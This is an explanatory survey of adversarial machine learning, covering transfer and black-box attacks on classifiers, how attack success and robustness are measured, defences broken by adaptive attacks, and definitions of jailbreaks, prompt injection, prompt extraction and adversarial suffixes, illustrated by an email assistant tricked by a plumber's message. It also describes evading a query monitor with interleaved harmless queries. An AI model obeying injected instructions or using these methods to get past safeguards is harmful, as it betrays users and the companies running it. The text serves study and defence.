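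The scale also leaves out some kinds of knowledge that matter in practice. In the attacks on SpamBayes that block a particular email, the attacker's main difficulty is guessing which words the email will contain. Huang and colleagues modelled this by assuming he knows a certain fraction of them. An attacker with the filter's complete source code could still fail by guessing the wrong words.

"Black-box" is the least precise of the three terms, because it covers at least three kinds of access. In a *score-based* attack, the model returns its confidence in each label. The attacker can use these scores to estimate the gradient without looking inside the model. In the simplest method, he raises one input by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

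∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ is a change of one unit to the i-th input alone, and the attacker calculates L from the returned scores. For a 100 × 100 greyscale image, estimating a single gradient this way takes 20,000 queries, so reducing the number of queries is the main challenge in black-box research. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

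In a decision-based attack, the model returns only a label. A very small change rarely alters the label, so the comparison above almost always gives zero. The Boundary Attack, an early method, instead starts from an input the model already gets wrong. It takes random steps towards the original image and discards any step that makes the model answer correctly.

In the most restricted case, the attacker cannot query the model before the real attempt. Some authors call this "no-box" and others "black-box".

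Some "black-box" attackers know a great deal, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) show in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). One of their examples comes from the paper that popularised projected gradient descent, a widely used attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step and brings the image back within the budget after each step. The paper tested three attackers that it called black-box. By Fenaux and Kerschbaum's classification, all three had the defender's training data and training algorithm, and two also knew the exact architecture. Vassilev and colleagues would presumably call these attackers grey-box.

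### Why researchers assume so much knowledge

Few attackers can read the parameters of a company's spam filter, and Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box analysis is still standard, mainly because it tests a system against the worst case, much as cryptographers do when they assume an idealised adversary. But we cannot tell from a successful white-box attack whether an outsider could have found it.

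Secrecy is also hard to rely on. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, and described this assumption as standard security practice. They pointed out that an attacker who knows nothing about the kind of boundary a model has may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, whereas one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. In 2010 they added that they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one.

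Vassilev and colleagues note a history of published defences that researchers had evaluated against relatively weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke. Their white-box category also includes *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker takes the defence into account.

But overestimating the attacker can also do harm because, as Barreno and colleagues accept, making an algorithm more robust against worst-case attacks will generally make it less effective on average. A mail provider that designs its filter to withstand an all-knowing spammer may lose more legitimate mail, even though no such spammer exists. White-box analysis is a good way to find out whether a defence works, but a poor guide to how much average performance a company should give up for it.

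### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker who can't see inside a model may still be able to attack it through a *substitute* (or *surrogate*) model trained for the same task. The attacker calculates adversarial examples on the substitute with white-box methods, then submits them to the target. If the target makes the same mistakes, the attack has *transferred*. Vassilev and colleagues describe two main approaches. In one, the attacker queries the target and trains the substitute on its outputs. In the other, the attacker trains several substitutes without querying the target and looks for inputs that fool them as a group.

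According to several studies, attacks transfer because different models trained for the same task tend to draw overlapping boundaries between the labels. An input that crosses one model's boundary therefore has a good chance of crossing another's. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work that identifies the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute model's complexity as two factors in how well attacks transfer.

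Transfer weakens the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. A transfer attack is white-box with respect to the substitute model and black-box with respect to the target, so a white-box result on one model may indicate a threat to another whose details are secret. The size of the threat depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and therefore on what the attacker knows about the target's data and design.

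### How much the attacker's knowledge is worth

Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to replace the terms black, grey and white box with something more exact. They divide the attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training algorithm and the defence. One piece of information *dominates* another if someone who has the first can efficiently work out the second. Scores dominate labels, for instance, because the predicted label is the one with the highest score. But neither the model's architecture nor a few of its predicted labels dominates the other, because an attacker who has only one cannot work out the other. These attackers therefore do not fit on a single scale from black to white.

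They collected 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, nearly all recent, and narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance. None of the 83 used any information about a defence. For undefended models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, they reported these success rates for untargeted attacks:

| What the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | about 96–100% |
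| Scores only | 98.5% |
| Labels only | 99.5% |
| No access to the model, but its training data, its training algorithm and a set of possible architectures | 72%, 80% and 93% in three attacks |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that undefended models are broken whatever the attacker knows, and that transfer "might not be as difficult as previously thought". The first conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for the second is weaker. They set aside a fourth transfer attack partly because it had so few reported results, and that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. The attacks also used different budgets and distance measures, and results varied greatly with the target. One attack fooled one network 90% of the time but another network only 45%.

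The results for defended models are even harder to compare. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that a transfer attack did about as well against defended models as two white-box attacks, which averaged about 42%. They give the transfer attack's average as 47.5%, but its five individual results average 42.5%. Those results range from 22% to 52%, and the model in the 22% case already misclassified 13% of unaltered images. The white-box attacks were tested on different defended models, so the similar averages do not show that transfer is as effective as full access.

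Fenaux and Kerschbaum also call training data critical to transfer. On CIFAR-10, an attack without data from the same source succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 87% and 93% for two attacks that had it. The claim seems plausible, but the 47% comes from a single custom-built model, and they treat that result as unreliable. Their most useful finding may be that most of the transfer attacks whose results they studied use the defender's own training algorithm to build the substitute, and that the papers do not list this among their assumptions.

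Alecci and colleagues met the same problem when they were trying to test the commercial models of large technology companies. They did not know what data or architecture the companies had used, so they did not know how to train a substitute. Their DUMB framework considers whether attacker and victim share a **d**ataset so**u**rce, **m**odel architecture and class **b**alance (the proportion of training examples with each label). Each may match or not, which gives eight cases.

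To test these cases, they collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks, which were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they trained 24 models, one for each combination of the two sources, three architectures and four class balances. They used every model as a substitute against every model for the same task, with seven attacks that calculate a perturbation. They also tried six simple changes that need no model, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. In total they ran 12,960 tests.

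A difference in architecture reduced the attacks' success most visibly. Attacks that worked well between models with the same architecture had almost no success between models with different architectures. The best attack, which was designed specifically to transfer, succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight cases on the men-and-women task, where the models were least accurate. Attacks on the nearly perfect bicycle models transferred poorly.

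Class balance also mattered. When only 20% of the training images belonged to one class, it was easy to make images of that class pass for the common one, but extremely hard to make images of the common class pass for the rare one. This asymmetry would help malware authors if malware is the rare class in a detector's training data, because they want malware to be classified as benign.

Alecci and colleagues also found that simple image changes were generally ineffective in absolute terms, although they call them "solid offensive black-box techniques". The most successful, the black square, also altered the image most. The simple changes did better than the calculated attacks in 24% of cases for two of the tasks and 30% for the third, mostly where the architectures differed. The comparison shows how badly many calculated attacks do when the substitute has the wrong architecture.

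This fits poorly with Fenaux and Kerschbaum's optimism about transfer, since the attackers in their survey often did not know the exact architecture either. The most likely explanation is the choice of attacks. Their survey covers recent methods, several of them designed for transfer, whereas most of the attacks Alecci and colleagues tested were not designed for it. Both studies are limited to images, so they provide little evidence about spam or malware.

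Alecci and colleagues point out that a real attacker without full access does not know which of the eight cases he is in, which a list of the attacker's knowledge does not show. A researcher can report that an attack transfers well when the architectures match, but the attacker has to choose an architecture without knowing whether it matches the target's, and may find out only when he tries the attack on the real system.

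## How the success of an attack is measured and claimed

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly under attack.

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack with a fixed perturbation budget then changes the predictions for 400 of those 950 to a wrong label. The model still labels 550 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its measured robust accuracy is 55%. The attack's success rate is 400/950, or about 42%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because the success rate excludes the 50 images that the model misclassified before the attack.

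*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original correctly for an attack to count as a success. A researcher who counts every wrong answer, including those the model made before the attack, would report 450/1,000, or 45%, for the same experiment.

### Attacks give an upper bound and proofs a lower one

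The true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attack tries only some of these perturbations. The image is not robust if one of them works, but if none do, a better attack might still succeed. The 55% is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

A lower bound requires a proof. A model has *certified robustness* on an image if someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. The proof is short for the linear classifier described earlier, which has 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01. Changing each input by at most ε moves the score by at most ε × Σ|wᵢ| = 100ε, so an image that scores +2 keeps a positive score for every ε below 0.02. For deep networks, calculating the worst case exactly is often too slow, even for networks of modest size. Researchers can use a cautious estimate instead, but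 it may fail to certify images that are robust.

Suppose such a certificate covers 300 of the images that the model classifies correctly. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 55%. For the 250 images that make up the difference, nobody has found either an attack or a proof. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof would raise the lower bound.

Certificates cover less than the word "certified" tends to suggest. Carlini and colleagues note that the proofs generally cover only the particular images tested and guarantee nothing about the next image the model receives. They also wrote in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust than anything researchers could certify.

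Researchers can tighten the upper bound by combining attacks image by image. If a second attack flips 350 images, including 100 that the first did not, the two attacks together flip 500 images and the measured robust accuracy falls to 45%. Reporting only the stronger attack would leave it at 55%.

The result also depends on the *query budget*, the number of inputs the attacker may submit to the model. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues did not consider 100,000 queries unusual for a black-box attack, whereas Vassilev and colleagues reported that recent methods use fewer than 1,000. The attacker's type of access to the model matters too. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that one defended model had a robust accuracy of 52% against projected gradient descent, which uses the model's gradient, but 81% against the Square Attack, which uses only its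 scores.

Attacks without a budget (a limit on how much the input may change), such as that of Szegedy and colleagues, should always succeed eventually, so the useful figure is the average or median size of the change they needed.

### Why the defender has to prove more

A defence has to withstand every attack that its threat model allows, so a single working attack refutes it, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Because nobody can try every attack, researchers expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of that defence.

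Random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker would search for it.

An attack refutes a defence's claim only if it stays within the limits stated in that claim. If a defence claims to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L2 change of 3 does not refute the claim, though it may still show that the defence has little practical value.

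### Three rounds of broken defences

The demand for adaptive attacks comes from experience with defenses that failed against them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images and defeated all of them. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets.

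One of the ten was a second neural network trained to tell altered digits from genuine ones. It caught 98% of altered digits when the attack didn't account for it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra label, "adversarial", and searched for altered images that this function labeled as the wrong digit rather than as adversarial. This attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

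The following year, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, the study's term for a form of *gradient masking*. Such a defence spoils the gradient that the attacker follows, but the adversarial examples still exist.

A defence might round every pixel to one of a few grey levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and useless to the attacker. But the rounded image is almost the same as the original, so the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's answer and leave it out when computing the gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps together still lead to an adversarial example. If a defence alters its input at random, the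 attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients and partly broke the other. The four of these tested on CIFAR-10 kept accuracies of 0% to 9% when used alone. One of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, a form of adversarial training, kept 47%.

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented thirteen recent defences, most of which had already undergone adaptive tests. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting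 it to their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period would have failed, but it does show that a claim to have evaluated adaptive attacks is weak evidence of robustness by itself. They conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

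### The 2019 checklist

Between the last two of these studies, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences. Its main requirements are to state a precise threat model, test the complete defence with adaptive attacks, report accuracy on unaltered inputs, and release the code and trained model. Releasing the code and model spares other researchers the work of rebuilding a defence, which had taken Athalye and colleagues five times as long as attacking it in their study of the ICLR defences.

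The checklist also includes tests that can reveal a faulty attack:

- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
- A larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate, and an unlimited one should raise it to 100%.
- White-box attacks should do better than black-box attacks. If they do worse, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

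Some reported results are impossible for any defence. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing at that budget. If a paper reports higher accuracy, its attack is flawed.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They also reject tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such tests only to show that some detectors failed even against an unaware attacker, and they later regretted not making this clear.

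### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Defended image classifiers have improved slowly. RobustBench, a public ranking of these classifiers, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Ten of them appear in *Auto-ART* (2026), with robust accuracies from 43% to 71%. *Auto-ART* calls the best of the ten, from 2023, state of the art, but RobustBench lists models published as late as 2024, and one of those may score higher. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported 47% for adversarial training at nearly the same budget, though with different attacks. An undefended network of that time classified 95% of unaltered images correctly.

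These scores are also upper bounds. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, which is convenient for ranking, but Tramèr and colleagues consider this kind of automation insufficient. An unusual defence might score well only because none of the four attacks is suited to it.

Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says it is still robust in tests but scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 83%. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider even robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved. They report that later, more demanding tests of some language-model defences have found less robustness than originally claimed.

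### The complaint that attacks face an easier test

Eykholt and colleagues think this history has made reviewers too suspicious of defences and too trusting of attacks. They argue that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect but accept attacks that assume privileges no real attacker would have.

The main example is a 2023 paper on hospital records. The hospital uses a model to flag staff who open patient files without a good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to open one particular file and makes other requests to disguise this. The attacker knows the model's parameters and some or all of the hospital's access log. With the whole log, the attack hides the target request 77% of the time and the covering requests 100% of the time. With only part of the log, the rates are 70% and 25%.

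Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the model and estimate how much of the log he would need. An average week contains 82,498 requests, and they take partial knowledge to mean 30% of these, or about 24,749. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests and have to infer more than 24,600 others correctly. An insider from the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the model.

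The estimate of 140 is probably too low, since one patient may involve several requests and staff also see some of what their colleagues do. But the criticism still holds, because the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 170 to invalidate it.

Their other evidence is less persuasive. They count 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at two major security conferences in 2023. The gap might reflect biased reviewing, but it might also mean that working defences are harder to build. They also describe a reviewer at ICLR 2020 who dismissed a defence as "merely a clever version of gradient masking" without having an attack that broke it. The dismissal may have been unfair, but Tramèr and colleagues' results from the same year gave reviewers good reason to be suspicious.

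Eykholt and colleagues also argue that researchers should defend the whole system, not only the model. They ran the Square Attack on a defended model until it succeeded, which took 72 queries on average. When a monitor checked for suspiciously similar queries, the attack succeeded in only 13 of 100 trials. An attacker could evade the monitor by sending enough harmless queries in between, but this took time, and he had to guess how many past queries the monitor stored. Monitoring doesn't protect against an attacker who has his own copy of the model, and they acknowledge that an attacker could also use harmless queries to train a substitute.

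The usual reply is that an attack paper only has to show that one attack is possible, while a defence makes a claim about all attacks. Eykholt and colleagues answer that a claim about all attacks is very hard to establish unless a realistic threat model limits its scope.

The reply works if the attack paper's claim is modest. An attack that assumes full knowledge of a model can refute a claim of white-box robustness, even if no outsider could carry it out. But it does not show that hospital staff could hide their snooping, which would require evidence about what staff can see and do. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers state whether they are studying real security problems or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge them accordingly. The hospital attack is weak as a study of a real security problem, but it may be sound as a contribution to scientific understanding.

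### Why success rates often cannot be compared

Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, even though they are all percentages. For images, they may be based on different models, budgets and distance measures, as in the transfer studies above. The attacks may also have different goals. Tramèr and colleagues note that most attack papers report targeted attacks, which are harder, while most defence papers report untargeted ones.

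Even success rates from a single paper can mislead. In Eykholt and colleagues' standard test, the Square Attack lowered the defended model's accuracy from 82.6% to 81.3%, a success rate of about 1.5%. In their 100 trials without a monitor, it succeeded every time against the same kind of model, but each trial ended only when the attack succeeded, and the changes presumably accumulated from one round to the next.

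The number of attempts is a particular problem for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. For each harmful request, the new method generated 392 answers and a scoring model picked the most promising. The rival got one answer. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

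1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 unaltered requests, with no jailbreak, to a model on which other researchers had measured a 31% success rate with one attempt per request. They made 50 attempts per request, using a setting that made the model's output more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, though a different judge decided what counted as success.

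The choice of judge matters because harmful text, unlike a wrong label, has no agreed definition. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose α is 50% for two models. A judge with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's answers would report 46%. If the rates are 90% and 30% on the second model's answers, it would report 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second looks much less safe.

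Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found this kind of disagreement in practice. They applied eight automated judges to the same answers from two language models. On 520 answers from one model, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% according to a human annotator. One judge rated this model as the safer of the two and another rated it as the less safe, while the human labels showed little difference. (The labels came from a single person, so they are not a perfect standard either.)

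Small samples add uncertainty, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also notes. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%, so another method that scores 45% may be no better.

Large differences are more reliable. Wan and colleagues also compared an attack that adds a calculated string of characters to the request with one that alters the model to suppress refusals. All eight judges gave the second attack a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher.

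## Terms for attacks on language models

The vocabulary of evasion and poisoning developed around classifiers such as spam filters. A *language model* takes a text, called the *prompt*, and continues it one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People can describe a task in the prompt, so the same model can translate, summarise or write code. An attacker can often write what he wants the model to do in ordinary language, without having to guess which words matter, as a spammer did with a filter.

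The terms for attacks on language models overlap, and people use them loosely. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who wrote the text, who is harmed, and whose rule the model breaks.

### An email with an instruction in it

Suppose Ana uses an email assistant built on a language model. The company that sells it has written a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and limits the assistant to handling email. Ana asks for a summary of a message from her plumber. In the message, he confirms a Tuesday appointment and, as a joke, asks any AI assistant reading it to end its reply with a pancake recipe.

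If Ana's summary ends with a recipe, the plumber has carried out an *indirect prompt injection*, because his instruction reached the model inside material it was reading for someone else. Ana bears the harm, which is trivial here, and the model has broken her rule, since she asked only for a summary.

If Ana asks for the recipe herself, and words her request so that the assistant ignores its restriction to email, she has carried out a *direct prompt injection*. In this case she breaks the company's rule, and the company bears the harm, perhaps a slightly larger computing bill.

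A *jailbreak* is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer is often not the company that sells the assistant. The word comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. The user usually gets what they wanted, and any victims are likely to be outside the conversation.

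In *prompt extraction*, an attacker obtains a system prompt that a company meant to keep hidden. The term applies whatever method the attacker uses. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry *Extract LLM System Prompt* covers both prompt injection and reading the prompt from a configuration file. MITRE notes that system prompts can be valuable intellectual property.

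An *adversarial suffix* is a string that an algorithm has calculated and the attacker appends to a request, usually for a jailbreak. It often reads as gibberish. If x is the request and t is the beginning of a compliant answer, the algorithm looks for a suffix s that makes t as probable as possible:

maximise p(t | x, s) over all strings s.

This is the closest relative of the image perturbations described earlier, but the suffix does not have to be small or hard to notice.

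| Term | Who writes the text | Who usually bears the harm | Whose rule the model breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation | The model developer's |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company running the application | That company's |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user | The user's, and often the company's |
| Prompt extraction | Usually the user | The company running the application | That company's |
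| Adversarial suffix | An algorithm, for any attacker | Depends on the attacker's aim | Depends on the attacker's aim |

The same sentence may or may not be an injection, depending on what the user has authorised. Suppose the plumber's email asks to move the appointment to Wednesday. If Ana has told the assistant to deal with the message, it should probably change her calendar. If she asked only for a summary, it should leave the calendar alone and tell her about the request.

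### Where the names came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was supposed to translate a text but instead followed an instruction in it. This happened even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such instructions. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He argued that it was a security exploit and more than an academic curiosity, because people were already building software on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into a single string.

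The same post describes prompt extraction, which Willison called leaking the prompt. He thought a carefully written prompt might be the main asset of some future startup. He soon added a real example, a recruitment company's Twitter bot that revealed its instruction to respond positively about remote work. He credited Goodside with the examples, linked to a recent academic paper on the same weakness, and did not claim to have discovered prompt injection himself.

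Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an attacker doesn't need access to an application if he can put text where the application will retrieve it, such as on a web page. This made prompt injection much more serious, because a user who had done nothing wrong could now be the victim.

### The comparison with SQL injection

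Willison took the term from *SQL injection*, a long-standing attack on websites that use databases. Such a website might build a database command by inserting whatever name a visitor types. A visitor who types part of a command instead can make the database run it. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

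Willison hoped that language models would eventually accept instructions and data separately in the same way. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already did but was still vulnerable. Four days after naming the problem, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to his original post that the solution he had hoped for was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

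The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a stronger objection in December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls the comparison dangerous. The author, a technical director at the NCSC, had met many security professionals who assumed that the two problems were alike. He explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If q is the developer's instruction and u is the untrusted text, a database with parameterised queries receives the pair (q, u), while the model receives one sequence, qu, and calculates

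p(next token | qu).

Developers can mark u as data or train the model to give q priority. These measures make injection harder, but David C says they add a distinction that the technology itself does not have. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a *confused deputy* is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Ana's assistant may be able to read and send her mail, which the plumber cannot do, so his instruction could make the assistant use that access for him. On this view, the builder of an assistant should assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage they can do.

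Willison and David C largely agree on the facts. The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of prompt injection well, since both occur when a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, but it wrongly suggests that a similar fix exists. Database defenders also had a long time to apply their fix. David C says SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and he fears companies are repeating the pattern by adding language models to most of their software.

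### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's responses through specific inputs, which can include getting past the model's safety measures, as a jailbreak does. SC Media, a security news site, repeats this account to explain the difference between the two terms.

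OWASP's definition also covers more than attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the August 2026 edition covers input from a legitimate or malicious user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. If Ana's plumber writes a clumsy email that confuses the assistant, this seems to count as prompt injection, although it is not an attack. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI systems, adds that under the new edition the input may be invisible to the user and may arrive as an image, a sound recording or something stored in the application's memory. The new edition also renames "System Prompt Leakage" as "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to other hidden material, such as descriptions of the tools the model can use.

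MITRE ATLAS has separate entries for *LLM Prompt Injection* and *LLM Jailbreak*. In a prompt injection, an adversary crafts malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, often by following the adversary's instructions instead of its original ones. In a jailbreak, the adversary uses a prompt or alters the model's parameters to make it override its safety behaviour and produce what it is meant to withhold. Someone who alters a downloaded model's parameters to stop it refusing requests has jailbroken it without injecting a prompt, so in MITRE's usage jailbreaking cannot be just a kind of prompt injection.

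The two entries still overlap. MITRE divides prompt injection by the route the text takes. *Indirect* injection covers text or other media that reaches the model through a separate channel, such as a website or database. *Direct* injection covers prompts from the model's own user, including attempts to get harmful content, which most people would call jailbreaks.

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's position. Its "direct prompting attacks" come from the user and include jailbreaks, while indirect prompt injection comes from a third party. NIST uses the word "injection" for combining untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party, so jailbreaking a model that has no system prompt doesn't count as injection when the user does it.

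David C also emphasises this joining of texts, but he defines prompt injection as something developers do. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content, then treat the model's response as though there were a firm boundary between the two. His definition describes a vulnerability, which exists before anyone exploits it, while MITRE's entry describes an attacker's action. A company that reports it "found a prompt injection" might therefore mean either that its software has a weakness or that someone has sent it a malicious email.

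Even writers who distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking find it hard to do so consistently. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as different techniques that attackers can combine, but also says that the most basic prompt injections make a chatbot ignore its guardrails.

It is clearer to keep "injection" and "jailbreak" apart, because either attack can occur without the other. The pancake recipe was an injection but not a jailbreak, since no developer trains a model to refuse recipes. If a user gets weapon instructions from a model with no other text in its prompt, that is only a jailbreak, because there was no one else's instruction to displace. An email that makes Ana's assistant write something it was trained to refuse would be both. Different people also have to deal with the two attacks. The developer trains the model to refuse, while the company that builds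 the assistant decides whether it can send mail without asking Ana first.

OWASP's broad usage is convenient for application developers, who want one list of everything that can go wrong through the model's input. OWASP (2026) says that the new list links its risks to the NIST and MITRE frameworks, which should help readers find the matching entries. But the definitions differ, so "tested for prompt injection" means little unless the testers say which definition they used.

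### Why these attacks are harder to study than image perturbations

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the small image perturbations that the field had focused on for a decade. Their paper first appeared in 2025, and they published it in 2026 under a blunter title, in which they say that this research "Is Not Making Any Progress".

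These attacks are hard to define partly because nothing limits the attacker. Researchers limited how much an attack could change an image because a classifier is right to say "dog" if the attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, since the developer wants the model never to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. The attacker may therefore write anything, and in some studies may also retrain the model. An attacker who could retrain an image classifier could trivially succeed by making it inaccurate. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and some successful attacks are worthless. If a user supplies a harmful passage and the model repeats it on request, the user learns nothing.

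These attacks are harder to optimize because there are no intermediate values between tokens, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient to a better prompt in small steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. According to Rando and colleagues, automated searches through such spaces are extremely inefficient, and human experts still find better attacks. The main study they cite dates from 2024, so the experts' advantage may have shrunk. The inefficiency also hurts defenders, who can't automatically generate the worst attacks to train against and mostly use attacks they already know.

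The unreliable judges discussed in the previous section make evaluation harder, and Rando and colleagues describe further problems. An attacker may fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Even a human reader may not know whether instructions for a bomb would work. Because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing everything, researchers also have to measure how useful it remains. And companies update their models without announcing it, so later researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

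Rando and colleagues also consider several replies. One is that the old problem was artificial and researchers have finally moved on to real ones. Researchers could have invented an equally tidy problem for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. This is a good answer to the charge that the field has made no progress, but it does not make the new problems easier to measure. Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because the developer only has to rule out certain outputs, not get every input right. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

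Some people also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, so a model that resists most users may still fail against a determined expert.

### The case of an unauthorised payment

The argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Suppose instead that Ana's assistant can make payments from her bank account, and an attacker sends an email intended to make it pay him. The attack succeeds if the assistant pays him without Ana's authorisation. If Ana asked only for a summary, she has authorised no payments, so any payment is a failure. A researcher can check this in the bank's records without asking anyone to judge whether a text is harmful.

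Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that researchers can measure its success directly, but a summary table in their paper lists defining success among the difficulties of prompt injection. It should not be listed for a narrow task like Ana's, though the difficulty does arise when the user delegates more. If Ana tells the assistant to pay all the bills in her inbox and someone emails her a false bill, it is unclear whether A includes that payment. But this is ordinary invoice fraud, which might also fool a human bookkeeper, and the email need not contain any instruction to the assistant.

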